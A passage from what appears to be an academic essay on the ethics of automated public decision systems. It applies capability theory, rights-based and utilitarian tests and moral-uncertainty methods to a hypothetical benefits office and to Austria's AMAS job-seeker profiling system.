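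Ratti and Graves divide conversion factors into personal, social and environmental. A bicycle gives people in the Netherlands a great deal of freedom because the country has cycle paths. It gives much less to someone who lives in a desert, cannot balance, or belongs to a community that disapproves of women cycling.

Sen held that equal resources can leave people unequally free. Suppose two claimants each receive £900 a month, and one of them would need to spend £150 of it on taxis because she uses a wheelchair and cannot board the bus. If local taxis carry wheelchairs, an extra £150 would make up the difference. If they don't, no payment the benefits office could plausibly make will get her to the doctor, and she needs a ramp on the bus instead. Sen's objection also applies to Rawls's wider list of primary goods, because what people hold does not show what they can do with it.

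Nussbaum's ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes planning one's own life; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. A surplus of one capability does not make up for falling below the threshold for another, though Ratti and Graves observe that it is unclear where the thresholds lie.

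### Applying this to the benefits office

A deployer can turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. Name the capabilities that the system could affect.
2. Set a minimum for each.
3. Find out who falls below it, and why.
4. Change the system or its surroundings until nobody does.

For the invented benefits office, the most obvious capability is being able to claim benefits. The office might set the minimum as completing a claim within two weeks without needing a favour. A claimant whose son fills in the form can claim only while the son is willing, and the son may want a share of the money. A second capability is being able to challenge a refusal, and the minimum might be getting reasons and putting one's case to a person. A third is being able to see a doctor without worrying about who will read the notes.

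The 1,500 people in the small group who cannot claim unaided fall below the first minimum under every online-only option. Suppose the office visits a sample of them and estimates what stops them from claiming alone.

| Obstacle | People | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No computer or internet connection | 500 | A staffed counter |
| Never learned to use a computer | 400 | A counter or telephone line |
| Cannot read the form's language well | 200 | Interpreters |
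| Blind, and the form does not work with a screen reader | 100 | A repaired form |
| Too ill to deal with the office at all | 300 | Home visits |

Few of these obstacles lie wholly in the person. The blind claimants could apply if the programmers labelled the boxes on the form properly. The office should also look for the same obstacles in the large group, where even 1% would be 900 people.

An assisted channel, with a counter, a telephone line, interpreters and a repaired form, would let 1,200 of the 1,500 claim. The other 300 cannot claim under the present caseworker system either, so keeping that system would not meet the minimum, and the office would have to add home visits whichever option it chose. Full automation would fail even with all this help, because people it wrongly refused could not put their case to anyone.

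That leaves human review and the form-only system, each with the assisted channel and home visits. The choice depends on the third capability, because only human review involves reading health records. If some claimants would stop telling their doctors about depression because the office might find out, reading the records would reduce their capability for health, and the office should choose the form-only system. If nobody would change their behaviour, both options meet all three minimums, and the office can choose the one with the higher average welfare. Someone who starts from rights may still object to reading the records.

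### Two conditions for permissible AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give the approach a mathematical form. They want ethicists and engineers to share precise terms and do not intend anyone to automate the judgments. The model covers anyone a system significantly affects, including job applicants who may not know that software is screening them. It starts with the equation

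b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for a person's resources, c for their own characteristics and s for the conditions of their society. The function f is a way of using the resources, and b is the resulting combination of functionings, roughly a way of living. To read a library book, for example, a person must have a library and a way to get there (x and s), be able to see and read (c), and choose to read the book (f).

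London and Heidari then define three sets:

- **Q**, the person's freedom, contains every way of living within reach.
- **Q\***, their real freedom, contains the ways of living in Q that meet the minimum for every basic capability.
- **M** contains the best lives in Q by the person's own considered values. A life belongs in M if no other available life is at least as good for all of the person's goals and better for one of them.

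M can contain very different lives, because the model does not reduce a person's goals to a single score. One life might include a better career and another more time with family, with neither better overall.

An interaction with a person is permissible only if it meets two conditions. First, it must not empty Q\*, so the person must still have at least one way of living above every minimum. Second, for every life that was in M before the interaction, the person must still be able to reach one at least as good by their own values.

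Suppose an older woman can live safely at home, where friends visit regularly, or move to a care home where she would also be safe and have company. Her children then install a camera in her home. Her friends dislike being filmed and stop coming, which leaves her too isolated at home to meet the minimum for affiliation. The first condition still holds because she could move to the care home. The second fails if the life she valued most was living at home with her friends visiting.

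The first condition is weak, as London and Heidari acknowledge. A system could take a great deal from a prosperous person without pushing them below any minimum. The condition also needs adjusting for people who already have no acceptable way of living, such as the 300 claimants whom even caseworkers cannot reach. A deployer must at least avoid making things worse for them.

The second condition seems too strong. A caseworker whose best available life included this job would lose that life under any of the automated systems. Redundancy pay would satisfy the condition only if it gave her access to a life at least as good for every one of her goals, including whatever she valued in the work itself. Taken literally, the condition would forbid most automation that eliminates someone's satisfying job. A deployer could more reasonably treat it as a presumption, so that removing someone's best available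 life requires a serious reason and an attempt to provide another.

### When a benefit is meaningful

A permissible system may still do nobody much good. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only lets a person do something new that they happen to like. A smart speaker that plays music without the owner having to find their phone provides a weak benefit to most people. Almost any product provides a weak benefit to somebody, so sellers can easily make such a benefit sound more important than it is.

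A meaningful benefit improves either Q\* or M. A system that plans supply routes after an earthquake can improve Q\* by helping people get back above the minimum for health or shelter. A model that builds web pages from plain instructions can improve M for a small trader whose main ambition is to make the business succeed. Neither improvement may prevent the person from living some other life that they had equal reason to want.

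The same feature can therefore matter much more to one person than to another. If the benefits office decides claims in minutes instead of weeks, a claimant with savings gains a little convenience, while one who is behind on the rent may avoid losing their home. If the office reports only the average time saved, its report won't show this difference.

London and Heidari add that relying on a system can make its failures more harmful. A website failure is a nuisance when claimants can still go to a counter, but it may leave them without money for food once the counter has closed. A deployer should therefore reassess a system after people have come to depend on it, even if the software has not changed.

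### Finding the assumptions in a design

Ratti and Graves look for problems earlier, while developers are still building the system. They ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from it, and how the design accounts for those factors.

One of their examples is the American health programme that predicted spending. Its developers in effect assumed that every patient had the things that access to care in the United States may depend on, such as a steady job, insurance and a nearby clinic.

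Another example is a hypothetical company that uses medical records to select diabetic patients for home-delivered meals. A patient without a freezer or microwave may be unable to use the meals. The company could also misread the records. A missing blood test could mean that a patient had no transport to the clinic, ignored the doctor's advice, or was monitoring their blood sugar carefully at home. The developers might also leave out scanned paper records because the text-recognition software makes mistakes. If those records come mainly from poorer districts, the model will learn little about the patients there.

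Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit in four steps:

1. The developers document how they built the system, from defining the problem to testing the model.
2. Software searches the documents for passages that involve conversion factors, using terms that the auditors have chosen.
3. Ethicists or social scientists compare those passages with what people would need in order to benefit.
4. The auditors and developers meet to discuss how to change the design.

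The second step saves time, but it is limited to what somebody wrote down. Developers who never thought about freezers will not have mentioned them, so the auditors in the third step have to notice what is missing, preferably after talking to patients. The audit also starts after the first version is built, when the company may be reluctant to change the system's purpose.

Fairness tests might not reveal these problems. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) divides any principle of distribution into a measure (what people receive) and a rule for sharing it out. A requirement of equal accuracy, for example, has accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule. Lundgard objects to the measures computer scientists use, because they treat accuracy, loans and university places as resources to allocate, although each is only a means to something else and is worth more to some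 people than to others.

Suppose a model that assesses benefits claims is 95% accurate for both deaf and hearing claimants. A hearing claimant who is wrongly refused phones the office and has the decision corrected the next day. A deaf claimant who is wrongly refused waits a month, because the office only takes complaints by phone. The model passes a fairness test that compares accuracy, but its mistakes do much more harm to deaf claimants.

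One could still measure accuracy but require more of it for deaf claimants. Lundgard rejects a similar proposal to give disabled people more money. Extra money may not get someone past an employer who refuses to adapt the workplace, and it can suggest that disability is a loss society should compensate. In the example, deaf claimants would probably gain more from being able to complain by text message than from another percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy still matters, because claimants need to complain only when they are wrongly refused.

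### Austria's profiling of job seekers

From 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system called AMAS to estimate how likely each unemployed person was to find work. According to the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) ruling *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), AMAS used ten kinds of information: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, the local labour market and how long the person's case had been open. It left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing.

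The AMS used regression equations, fitted to the records of past job seekers, to sort people into three classes.

| Class | Prediction | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High prospects | At least a 66% chance of three months' work within seven months | Little |
| Medium prospects | Everyone else | The most, including expensive training |
| Low prospects | Less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years | Less training, more counselling |

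The reasoning was that people with high prospects would find work anyway, while people with low prospects often would not find work even after a costly course. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, two German legal scholars, write that the AMS planned to allocate its resources by class from 2020. Advisers would have had to use the system from 1 January 2021, though they could overrule its classification.

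The research firm that built the model published an example equation in 2018 that lowered the score by 0.14 for women, by a further 0.15 for women with care duties, and by 0.67 for people with a health impairment. Care duties did not lower men's scores. These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds of finding work, so their effect on the probability depends on where it starts. A 50% chance drops to about 47% for a woman, and to 43% if she also has care duties. A health impairment alone lowers it to 34%.

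A lower score could lead to more support or less, depending on the class boundary. A man with a 67% chance of short-term work would be in the high class, while a woman with an otherwise identical record would be at about 64%, in the medium class, which received the most support. At the lower boundary, a woman's lower score would reduce her support. If the long-term equation used the same weights, a man with a 28% chance would be in the medium class, while a woman with care duties and an otherwise identical record would be at 23%, in the low class. Less would then be spent on her training because of the disadvantages that women like her had faced from employers and a lack of nurseries.

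Defenders of the model can fairly say that it only described these disadvantages, and that leaving out sex would make the predictions for women too optimistic. That would be a good answer if the AMS had used the model to find where discrimination was worst, but it is a less convincing reason for rationing support. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) distinguishes building values into a system's design from judging the system's goals from outside. An engineer could change the weight for care duties, but spending most on the medium class was a policy that needed its own defence.

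### The efficiency case and the capability case

Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, argued that the tool would have made support much faster and got more people into work, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The opposition politician Belakowitsch (2021) told the Nationalrat, the lower house of the Austrian parliament, that the algorithm did nothing except sort people out. Another speaker in the same debate called it effective support for finding people jobs and pointed out that testing had begun under a minister from Belakowitsch's own party (Nationalrat, 2021).

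Suppose the AMS can pay for 100 training places. A course raises a person's chance of finding work by 4 percentage points in the high class, 15 in the medium class and 7 in the low class. The 100 places would put 15 more people in work if they all went to the medium class, and 7 more if they all went to the low class. The efficiency argument would then lead a utilitarian to favour the medium class, unless a job did more than about twice as much good for someone in the low class, which is possible after years of unemployment.

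But AMAS predicted whether someone would find work, not how much a course would help them. The British liver score had faults, but it did compare survival with and without a transplant. If training raised the chances of people in the low class by 20 percentage points, sending the money to the medium class would be a mistake even on utilitarian grounds.

A capability theorist would use the same classification differently. Nussbaum counts being able to seek work on equal terms as part of control over one's environment. If the minimum is a reasonable chance of finding a job, the low class roughly lists the people who fall below it, and the AMS should find out why each of them is there. Suppose 40 people in the low class cannot work because they have no childcare, and a nursery place costs as much as a course and raises a parent's chance of finding work by 30 percentage points. Forty nursery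 places and 60 courses for the medium class would put 12 + 9 = 21 more people in work, six more than spending everything on courses for the medium class.

In this example, the capability approach also leads to the more efficient plan, because it treats a lack of childcare as something that can change, whereas AMAS recorded care duties as a fact about the job seeker. If nothing helped people in the low class much, a utilitarian would spend the money elsewhere, while Nussbaum would say that the state still owes them a decent minimum, perhaps as subsidised work.

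The AMS could reply that its plan already did something like this, since counselling may be more useful than a course to somebody with debts or an illness. This may be true of many people in the low class. The harder case is a woman in that class who wants the course and could finish it. If she disagreed with her adviser about her prospects, the adviser had to record her view in the support agreement. But the law gave her no right to any particular support, so she could still be left without the training.

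### Five years in court

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis. The authority argued that profiling creates new information about people, which a public body may do only if a statute clearly allows it. It also thought that leaving the final decision to advisers offered too little protection, because this safeguard rested on internal guidelines, and advisers with less time for each interview might routinely adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020.

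In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment. It agreed with the employment service that advising job seekers is a service rather than an exercise of official power, so Austria's stricter rule about statutes did not apply. EU data protection law still applied, and it generally forbids decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. Two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) discusses the two cases together.

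The AMAS case went back to the Federal Administrative Court for a fresh review, and on 1 September 2025 that court found no breach of data protection law. The judges relied on the fact that advisers could use other information and override the system, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. IOE's *Austria*, a summary for employers' organisations, goes further than this outcome supports when it reports that the court that sent the case back confirmed AMAS was automated decision-making.

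Kopf told reporters that the AMS would not revive the system despite the victory. After the ban, the AMS had to delete everything connected with it, which he says destroyed almost all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million. He also said that anyone starting today would probably use AI instead of regression.

The judges had to decide whether advisers or the software would make the decisions. A capability assessor would also ask what someone placed in the low class could still obtain. An adviser with full authority but no training budget could not have given her much. Because the AMS never made the system compulsory, nobody knows how often advisers would have overridden it in ordinary use.

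### Choosing the capabilities and their weights

Philosophers have never agreed on a list of capabilities, and Nussbaum's is so broad that two assessors could use it and reach different verdicts. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose in *Envisioning Communities* that the affected communities work as partners throughout the project and decide which capabilities matter.

This makes the choice more legitimate but not always easier. Members of a community may disagree, and the most confident may do most of the talking. People who have long had very little may also ask for very little, a problem Bondi and colleagues recognise when they say that preferences depend on circumstances. A list such as Nussbaum's can help as a check. If claimants never mention being able to challenge a refusal, the office should ask whether they don't care about it or have never thought it possible.

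Deciding on a single deployment also requires much less agreement than settling on a theory of justice. People who disagree about whether justice includes play or concern for other species can still agree that someone entitled to an income should be able to claim it.

The lack of weights causes more trouble. London and Heidari avoid weights by calling one life better than another only if it is at least as good in every respect. If one system improves claimants' health and another gives them more privacy, their model may not rank the two. The office then has to decide and give its reasons, which may be more honest than ranking the systems with made-up weights.

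### How much the office would have to know

Money is easier to measure than capabilities, which depend on each person's health, family, skills and surroundings. Lundgard calls this a tension between sensitivity and publicity. A measure should be sensitive to differences between people, but the public must also be able to understand and check it. Rawls's defenders argue that no measure can do both, because finding out what everyone can do would require a lot of private information, and comparisons between people in different circumstances would be unclear.

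The objection is serious for any office that tries to score each claimant's capabilities. If an employment service added debts, addiction and housing to its model, it would understand more fully what keeps people out of work, but it would also hold information that many claimants would be frightened to let it keep.

But an office can often examine its own procedure without examining every claimant. It could watch 50 volunteers fill in the form, including some who rarely use a computer, and publish how many finished and where the others got stuck. It could also open the counter to everyone without asking for proof of need. This would add to the office's costs, because some people who could have applied online will use the counter, but nobody would have to disclose an illness or admit that they cannot read.

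### When the budget cannot lift everyone

Nussbaum's thresholds do not allow an office to trade one central capability against another, but the office can run out of money before it has met them all. Suppose help at the counter costs £50 a person, a home visit costs £400, and the office has £60,000. It can help the 1,200 people who need help at the counter or 150 of the 300 who need a home visit.

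If the aim is to lift as many people as possible above the minimum, the office should choose the counter. But counting people in this way always puts those who are cheapest to help first, and the 300 may wait for ever. The Austrian plan similarly put most of the money where the AMS expected the best return. If the office instead reserved £15,000 of its budget for home visits, it would help 900 people at the counter and visit 37 others.

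Nussbaum calls a choice like this tragic, because whichever group the office leaves out has not received what justice requires. She does not say which group should come first this year, but she thinks the government should work towards a future in which nobody has to make the choice. On her view, the office should not treat the matter as closed once the counter is open, as an office that only maximised total welfare might.

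The threshold can also distort decisions. If the minimum is having a claim decided within two weeks, an office under pressure may concentrate on cases that would otherwise take 15 days and neglect those that take three months. Publishing how far people fall below the minimum, as well as how many do, makes this neglect harder to hide.

### Deciding what is good for other people

Nussbaum argues that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free to use them or not, which is her answer to the objection that a list of things everyone should be able to do tells people how to live. An office that offers help at a counter respects this freedom, since claimants who prefer the website can ignore it, but it would not respect it if it made everyone without computer skills take a course before they could claim.

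London and Heidari allow some interference with a competent adult under four conditions. The person interfering must know what the adult would choose after proper reflection. The adult must be unaware of some fact that would change their choice, and there must be no opportunity to tell them. The interference must also not burden the adult more than the mistake would. Their example is a man who pulls a distracted friend off a train going the wrong way, where stopping the whole train or injuring the friend would have been too much.

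If an adviser refused to fund a woman's nursing course because her score was low, and claimed to be protecting her from disappointment, the refusal would fail at least the third condition, because the adviser could instead tell her the score and what it means. The refusal might still be right if the budget should go to someone else, but then the adviser should give that reason.

### What a company owes

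Nussbaum assigns the duty to secure capabilities mainly to governments, which can raise taxes and build nurseries. It would be unreasonable to expect a firm that sells budgeting software to make sure its customers have adequate housing.

London and Heidari's two conditions for permissible interactions suggest one way to divide the responsibility. They apply to whoever deploys a system, so neither a company nor a government may push people below a minimum. Providing a meaningful benefit is praiseworthy, but the conditions do not require it. On this reading, a bank need not teach its customers to use a computer. But if closing the last branch in a town leaves some of them unable to pay their rent, the bank has taken away something they could do before and should offer them another way to pay.

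The division is less clear when a company does a government's work. If the benefits office hires a contractor to run its claims system, claimants still have the same needs and usually cannot choose another supplier. The office should write the minimums into the contract, check that the contractor meets them, and keep enough staff to take over if it does not.

Companies can also take on duties by making people depend on them. Suppose a firm offers a free app that guides blind people through a city, and its users move to flats they could not safely reach without it. The firm did not owe them the app, but if it shuts the service down overnight, some will be unable to get to work or to a doctor, and they will be worse off than if they had never relied on it. The firm should at least give them time to make other arrangements, and let somebody else run the app if anyone is willing.

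## Deciding when the tests disagree

A benefits office that applied all four tests would now have four different answers.

| Test | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Full automation | 6.10 million points |
| Average of the worst-off group | Automation with human review | 43 points |
| Individual rights | Form-only system with review | Keeps the hearing, leaves bank and health records alone |
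| Capabilities | No automated option as it stands | 1,500 people unable to claim unaided, against 300 now |

The office can run only one system. If its director chose by the theory they find most convincing, claimants who hold a different theory would have little reason to accept the result. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several rules for combining the tests, and the choice of rule can affect the decision as much as the tests do.

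### Exclude first, then compare

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes that deployers first reject every use that breaches a minimum right, then compare the remaining options on everything else. Ahn prefers this to a single weighted score, which hides the conflict and lets average benefits offset a serious threat to somebody's dignity. *Formal Raising* (2026) applies a similar idea to the actions of one AI system. If the system can avoid a minor inconvenience only by discriminating, it must accept the inconvenience, whatever priority its designers gave to convenience.

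In the benefits office, only the caseworkers and the form-only system passed the rights test, so the office would choose the form-only system, which scores 110,000 points higher. This way, nobody has to decide how many points a hearing is worth, and claimants know in advance what the office will never do to them.

But the result depends heavily on the list of minimums. If the office adds that nobody who can claim today may lose that ability, that rules out the form-only system too, and the caseworkers stay. If it requires that everyone be able to claim, no option qualifies, because even the caseworkers fail 300 people. *Formal Raising* has the system report when no option meets every requirement, so that people can deal with it. The office should do the same, because it will be tempted to drop a requirement without telling anyone.

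Rights on the list can also conflict with each other. According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), any ranking of fundamental rights is hard to defend in the abstract, but a ranking for a particular deployment is less controversial. In its example, a developer who has to train a system quickly during a lethal pandemic uses clinical data without the patients' consent, which puts public health above privacy. That ranking would not justify a benefits office reading health records outside a pandemic.

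### How the order settles the result

The office can get any of its four options by changing what it checks before it compares total welfare.

| Conditions an option must meet first | Highest total among the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Full automation |
| Claimants get a hearing | Automation with human review |
| A hearing, and no unnecessary reading of records | Form-only system with review |
| Both of these, and nobody loses the ability to claim | Caseworkers |

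If the office instead started with the worst-off group's average, it would choose human review without considering privacy. Later tests matter only when the earlier ones leave more than one option.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) demonstrates this with a planning program that uses two moral theories, utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing. The program selects the best utilitarian plan when utilitarianism ranks higher, and the plan that avoids stealing when the ranking is reversed. An official who describes "rights first, benefits second" as a neutral procedure has therefore already favored rights over utilitarianism. That may well be the right choice, but the official owes utilitarians an argument for it.

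### Scoring and weighting

Other methods put the conflicting values on one scale. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) gives cost-benefit analysis and multiple-criteria analysis as examples. In a common version, the office scores each option on each value, from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best, then averages each option's scores. The rights scores below are judgments. Human review gets 50 because it keeps the hearing but still involves reading the records.

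| Option | Total welfare | Worst-off group | Rights | Ability to claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 0 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Full automation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Automation with human review | 70 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 55 |
| Form-only system with review | 37 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 56 |

With equal weights, the caseworker option scores highest. Anyone can see the weights, argue about them and work out how much they would have to change to alter the result. A large gain on one test can also outweigh a slight loss on another, which a strict minimum never allows. But for the same reason, the office can give up the hearing in exchange for gains on other tests. If total welfare gets more than 62.5% of the weight and the other tests share the rest equally, full automation scores highest.

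The scale also lets an option that nobody would choose change the ranking. Suppose a manager adds a fifth option, a fully automated phone app that gives the two groups 62 and 34 points and leaves 3,000 people in the small group unable to claim. Nobody would choose the app, because the existing full-automation option is at least as good in every respect. But the app is now the worst option for ability to claim, so the other automated systems rise from 0 to 56 on that test. The form-only system's average becomes 70, and it overtakes the caseworkers. The office can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before it knows the options, for example by giving 0 to a system that nobody in the small group can use.

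*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns public space, warns that choosing how to measure and aggregate is a political decision that can hide harms to minorities. Other departments may then pass the score around as if it were a neutral fact. A board that receives only the table's last column would not learn that the form-only system excludes 1,500 people.

### Treating the theories as uncertain

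The director might honestly not know which theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should handle this much as they handle uncertainty about facts. A theory's *choiceworthiness* for an option is the strength of the reasons it gives for choosing that option, and a person's *credence* in a theory is how likely they think it is to be true. When the theories are comparable, one should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

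EC(option) = p₁ × CW₁(option) + p₂ × CW₂(option) + …

Here p₁ is the credence in the first theory and CW₁ is that theory's choiceworthiness for the option, and so on.

This rule can favour an option that no theory ranks first. In one case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is choosing a treatment and is evenly divided over whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. One treatment is fine if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does. A second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. They think Susan should choose the third, even though she is certain it is slightly wrong, because each of the others risks a grave wrong.

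Suppose the director has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory concerned only with hearings and privacy. Full automation produces 90,000 more points than human review, or 54,000 when weighted by 60%. Full automation therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness only if denying everyone a hearing is less bad than losing 135,000 points, since 40% of 135,000 is 54,000. By the same method, human review ranks above the form-only system only if reading the records is less bad than losing 150,000 points.

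Neither theory says how many points of welfare a hearing is worth. MacAskill and colleagues discuss three objections to making such comparisons:

- There is often no obvious way to do it. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might be giving their welfare extra weight or giving everyone else's less, and the choice affects how much the theory has at stake.
- A natural comparison can let one theory swamp another. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. On one comparison, discussed by the philosopher Brian Hedden, a person should support it unless they are more than 99.99% sure that average happiness is what matters, because the theory that counts total happiness has billions of lives at stake.
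- The units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by ten changes nothing within the theory but gives it ten times the influence.

They reply that some comparisons are easy. Two utilitarians who agree about humans but disagree about animals can use the value of saving a human life as a common unit. When theories can't be compared, they propose treating the theories like voters, with votes in proportion to credence, and rescaling each theory's numbers to have the same spread so that theories with equal credence have equal influence.

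If a theory only ranks the options, the Borda rule can score them by giving each option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose the office gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. The rights test ranks the form-only system first, then caseworkers, human review and full automation. The capability test ranks caseworkers first, then the form-only system, human review and full automation. If the four tests get equal credence, the form-only system wins with 8 points, ahead of human review with 7, caseworkers with 6 and full automation with 3. Human review overtakes the form-only system if utilitarianism gets more than 40% of the credence and the other tests share the rest equally.

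Comparing options two at a time can instead produce a cycle. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager who must hire a single mother, a well-qualified graduate or a young man from a poor background. Given the manager's credences in three moral views, the mother is more likely than not to be a better choice than the graduate. The same is true of the graduate compared with the young man, and of the young man compared with the mother.

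Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda voting rule can also lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory they find at all plausible. The paper makes the same argument about equalising the spread and following one's favourite theory.

Expected choiceworthiness also has trouble with absolute prohibitions. If the director has even 1% credence that denying a hearing is infinitely wrong, that possibility outweighs everything else. If the director also has some credence in a theory that makes *keeping* the caseworkers infinitely wrong, the sum is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble for decisions under ordinary uncertainty about facts, and that one might treat an absolute prohibition as ranking the options without measuring how much worse one is than another. That stops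 the prohibition from outweighing all the other theories, but it is then no longer absolute.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, would also vary the credences with the circumstances. Their example is a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade lasts. Because the robot cannot reliably forecast whether the blockade will last, they would give less weight to the utilitarian case for saving the insulin. But adjusting the weights separately for each action can make an option lose to one that every theory ranks below it. Szabo and Modgil compare this to a statistical paradox and do not consider it fatal. For the benefits office, it would be simpler to correct the forecast. Doubt about the 64 points promised for the large group is a reason to lower that estimate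 rather than the credence in utilitarianism.

A public office must also settle whose credences to use. A director's private doubts may be a good guide to the director's own life, but they are a weak basis for deciding how 100,000 people will claim an income.

### Terms that people with different views can accept

Rawls's idea of *public reason* addresses this difficulty by asking people to settle basic political questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept, rather than reasons that depend on one religion or one complete moral philosophy. Binns applies the idea to algorithms, since people can reasonably disagree about both the reliability and the morality of an automated decision. On this approach, the office would need to show why a non-utilitarian should accept full automation, and saying that it maximises welfare would not be enough.

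Stakeholders can accept the same design requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them. Van de Poel calls this an *overlapping consensus*, a term borrowed from Rawls. For example, a utilitarian might want human review because it catches software faults, a rights theorist because claimants are owed a hearing, and a Rawlsian because wrongful refusals fall hardest on the poor.

London's *Challenges to Evaluating Emerging Technologies and the Need for a Justice-Led Approach* offers a substantive basis for such agreement. People in an open society want different things, but they share a higher-order interest in being free to form, pursue and revise a plan of life. New technology always sets some people back. For example, people who loved working in the ice trade lost something when refrigeration arrived. London would not call such a setback an injustice unless it threatens the shared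 interest, in which case social institutions should step in.

London's distinction helps the office compare the two groups' complaints. A claimant who waits a little longer for a decision has suffered a setback. Someone who cannot claim an income at all will struggle to pursue any plan, so the 1,500 have a much stronger complaint than people in the large group who miss a few points. This approach comes close to the capability test and gives Rawlsians much of what they want. It does not require the office to hold everyone back until all can benefit equally, a requirement London rejects as levelling down.

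London also warns against judging systems one at a time. Models for housing, credit and benefits might each treat their applicants acceptably but together keep the same people at a disadvantage. The benefits office should therefore find out whether the people its form excludes have also lost their bank branch and their job centre.

A utilitarian can object that the approach is less neutral than it looks. If enough people each lose a little of what they care about, the total loss is large, and calling that loss a mere setback assumes that it matters less. What most people find reasonable may also reflect a prejudice they share. A society that distrusts benefit claimants might easily agree that claimants should give up their privacy.

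### Leaving the decision to a fair procedure

The benefits office could also ask the people affected to help decide. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that collecting many people's preferences is not enough. It argues that communities should also help define the criteria, that disagreement should stay visible, and that institutions should be able to revise the result. For the office, this would mean asking claimants what a good decision is before anyone scores the options.

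But a procedure has its own bias. In a simple vote where everyone supported what was best for their own group, full automation would win by 90,000 to 10,000, no matter how much the small group lost. Negotiation has a similar weakness. Van de Poel points out that a compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect people who are marginalised or not yet born. If any group can veto a feature, the procedure will favour the rights test instead.

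Van de Poel describes a middle course of including features that most stakeholders want ("value flows") and avoiding features that some of them strongly oppose ("value dams"). A hearing would probably be a flow, and reading health records would probably be a dam. This protects small groups better than voting does, but someone still has to decide which objections are strong enough and exclude those that don't deserve to count, such as a strong objection to sharing a waiting room with migrants.

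Consultation is also worth little if it cannot change anything, as when Amsterdam ran its pilot despite the claimants' council's opposition. Ahn judges participation by whether the risks people raise affect decisions to modify, suspend or end a system.

### Looking for a design that removes the conflict

Before choosing a rule to settle the disagreement, the office should check whether it needs one. Van de Poel describes how specifying a value differently or inventing a new option can reduce a conflict between values.

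Privacy can mean keeping information secret, controlling who gets it, or having it flow only where people would find it appropriate. If privacy means secrecy, the office should leave the records unlinked. If it means control, claimants could choose to link them. If it means appropriate flow, checking income with a bank might be acceptable, while reading a doctor's notes would not. The office must choose a meaning it could defend to claimants, not just the one that permits the system it prefers.

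The office could also create a new option by adding the assisted channel that the capability test called for, including the staffed counter, to the form-only system. Suppose the cost of the channel lowers the large group's average from 61 to 60.5, while the small group's average rises from 42 to 44. The total is then 90,000 × 60.5 + 10,000 × 44 = 5,885,000 points.

| Option | Large group | Small group | Total (millions) | Unable to claim |
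|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 60 | 40 | 5.800 | 300 |
| Full automation | 64 | 34 | 6.100 | 1,500 |
| Form-only system with review | 61 | 42 | 5.910 | 1,500 |
| Form-only system with review and assisted channel | 60.5 | 44 | 5.885 | 300 |

The redesigned system meets a minimum requirement from each test. Its total is 85,000 points higher than today's, and the worst-off group does better than under any of the four original options. Claimants get a hearing, and nobody reads their records. Everyone who can claim today can still do so.

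This system does not fully satisfy every approach. Strictly, utilitarianism sets no minimum and demands only the highest total, and this system scores 215,000 points less than full automation. Nussbaum would say that the office still owes home visits to the remaining 300 people, which would cost £120,000 at £400 each. If adding the same channel to automation with human review had the same effect, the groups would reach 61.5 and 45, so a Rawlsian who does not count the privacy of these records among the basic liberties would prefer that combination.

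### Who should bear the cost

Compared with full automation, people in the large group each give up 3.5 points, while those in the small group gain ten on average. The large group is still half a point better off than today, whereas full automation would leave the small group six points worse off. A smaller gain is easier to justify to each person in the large group than a loss is to each person in the small group, although a utilitarian would give a forgone gain the same weight as an equal loss.

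The loss within the small group is harder to defend. If the 1,200 people who now get help do as well as everyone else in their group who can claim, all of these claimants average about 45. Without the channel, the 8,500 who could already use the website would have averaged nearly 48, so they lose about 2.6 points each, five times as much as people in the better-off group. If points could be moved one for one, limiting the loss for these 8,500 people to half a point would take only another 0.2 points from each member of the large group.

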